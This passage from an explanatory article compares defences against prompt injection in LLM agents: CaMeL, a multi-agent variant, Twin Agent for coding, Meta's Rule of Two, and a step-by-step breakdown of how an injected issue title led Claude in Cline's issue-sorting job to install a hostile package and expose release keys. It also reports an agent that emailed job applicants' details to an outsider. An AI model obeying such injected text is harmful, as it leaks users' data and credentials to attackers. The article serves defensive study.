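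3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security policies.

In the README example, a stranger's sentence asks for an empty file named after a fruit. The privileged model's program would read the README, have the quarantined model draft a version with installation steps, and save the result. Even if the quarantined model followed the stranger's instruction, the attack would fail because the program has no step that creates another file. The sentence could still spoil the wording of the new README.

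Outside text can't add steps to the program the privileged model writes, but it can influence which branch runs if the program includes something like "if the tests fail, do this". It can also change the data that goes into a permitted step, such as the contents of an email, so CaMeL also needs policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email would also let through a plausible message full of secrets, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises the policies for having no natural way to express rules about a whole run, such as a requirement that something eventually happen.

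The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its request to another. The second agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

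They then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The attacks had fixed wording, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. CaMeL could still help such a model because its protection doesn't depend on attacks being this weak.

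### Why coding is a hard case

A coding agent often can't plan before it reads. For example, it may run the tests and use the resulting error to decide which file to open next. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how much separation reduces performance in this kind of work. For their coding test, they hid instructions in bug reports from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The table gives their results for fixed attacks.

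| Task and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

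Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL fewer retries than usual, which lowered its score by a few points. The zero is for strict separation, not CaMeL. Under strict separation, the agent that could edit the code received nothing from the bug report, so it lacked the information needed to fix the bug.

Twin Agent relaxes the separation. One agent reads the bug report but can't act, and sends hints of at most 100 characters to a second agent, which can act. The limit is meant to leave room for a useful clue but seldom for a persuasive attack. A detector also screens the hints. An attack designed for this system succeeded 4.7% of the time. The defence roughly doubled the cost of each task.

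This approach looks more practical for coding than CaMeL, but it offers no guarantee. The test treated only the bug report as hostile, but the second agent could also read the project's files and the output of its own commands, so an injection in a README would have reached it directly. Separating models also can't control what a stranger's test file does when the agent runs it, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

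### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test to apply when they design an agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these abilities in one session:

- **A:** processing untrusted input
- **B:** reaching sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** changing things or communicating with the outside

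An agent that needs all three should at least get a person's approval, or some other reliable check, before it acts.

A coding agent on a developer's own account usually has all three. Meta's example of a compliant coding agent has B and C. It can change production systems but reads only material filtered by author. This suits a company's internal code better than a project that depends on strangers' packages and bug reports. For open-source work, A and C may be easier, since the code is already public and the agent can run in a sandbox without keys. A company that wants its agent to read private code and the open web could choose A and B, and have a person approve every change that leaves the sandbox.

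Meta gives no success rates for the rule, and its effect depends on how carefully developers count which of the three properties a system has. Cline's issue-sorting job clearly had A and C. It seemed to have little of B, but the shared cache gave it a way to the release keys. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

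### The Cline attack, link by link

If the attacker took the route that Khan described, each of these safeguards would have broken one link.

| Link | Safeguard that breaks it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title reaches Claude | Start the job only for trusted users | Strangers get no automatic reply |
| Claude installs the attacker's package | Give Claude no command tool | Claude can't test reported bugs |
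| The package's code plants files in the shared cache | Run the job in a separate repository | More to set up and maintain |
| The nightly release loads those files | Build releases without the cache | A few minutes per build |
| The planted code copies the release keys | Use brief keys that cover only test versions | Separate accounts and package names |
| The npm key still works after Cline replaces its keys | Test that the old key fails | A few minutes |
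| The attacker publishes from outside the pipeline | Accept releases only from the project's build job | No quick manual releases |
| Developers install the release | Check attestations, or wait a day | Later updates |

Breaking any of the first four links would have protected the keys. A network filter might not have broken the second link, because the job needed access to GitHub and, in Khan's version of the attack, the package was also on GitHub.

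Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. The approval step came at the wrong point to stop the attacker, who published straight to npm with the stolen key, so nobody was asked to approve the release.

After removing the issue-sorting job, Cline said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and unable to run commands. It removed caches from every job that handles release keys. When it replaces a key, it now tests whether the old one still works. In February it had relied on an npm page that didn't list the exposed key. Its build job now publishes to npm with a short-lived proof of identity, so there is no long-lived npm key to steal, and each release carries an attestation.

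That last change would have stopped somebody from using a stolen key days later. With that change alone, hostile code inside the release job could still publish while the job runs and get a genuine attestation for the result. Removing the cache closes the route Khan described into the release job.

Cline is also setting up a formal process, with deadlines, for handling reports from security researchers. Khan had reported the flaw almost four weeks before somebody opened the malicious issue, so acting on the report promptly would have blocked the first step of the attack.
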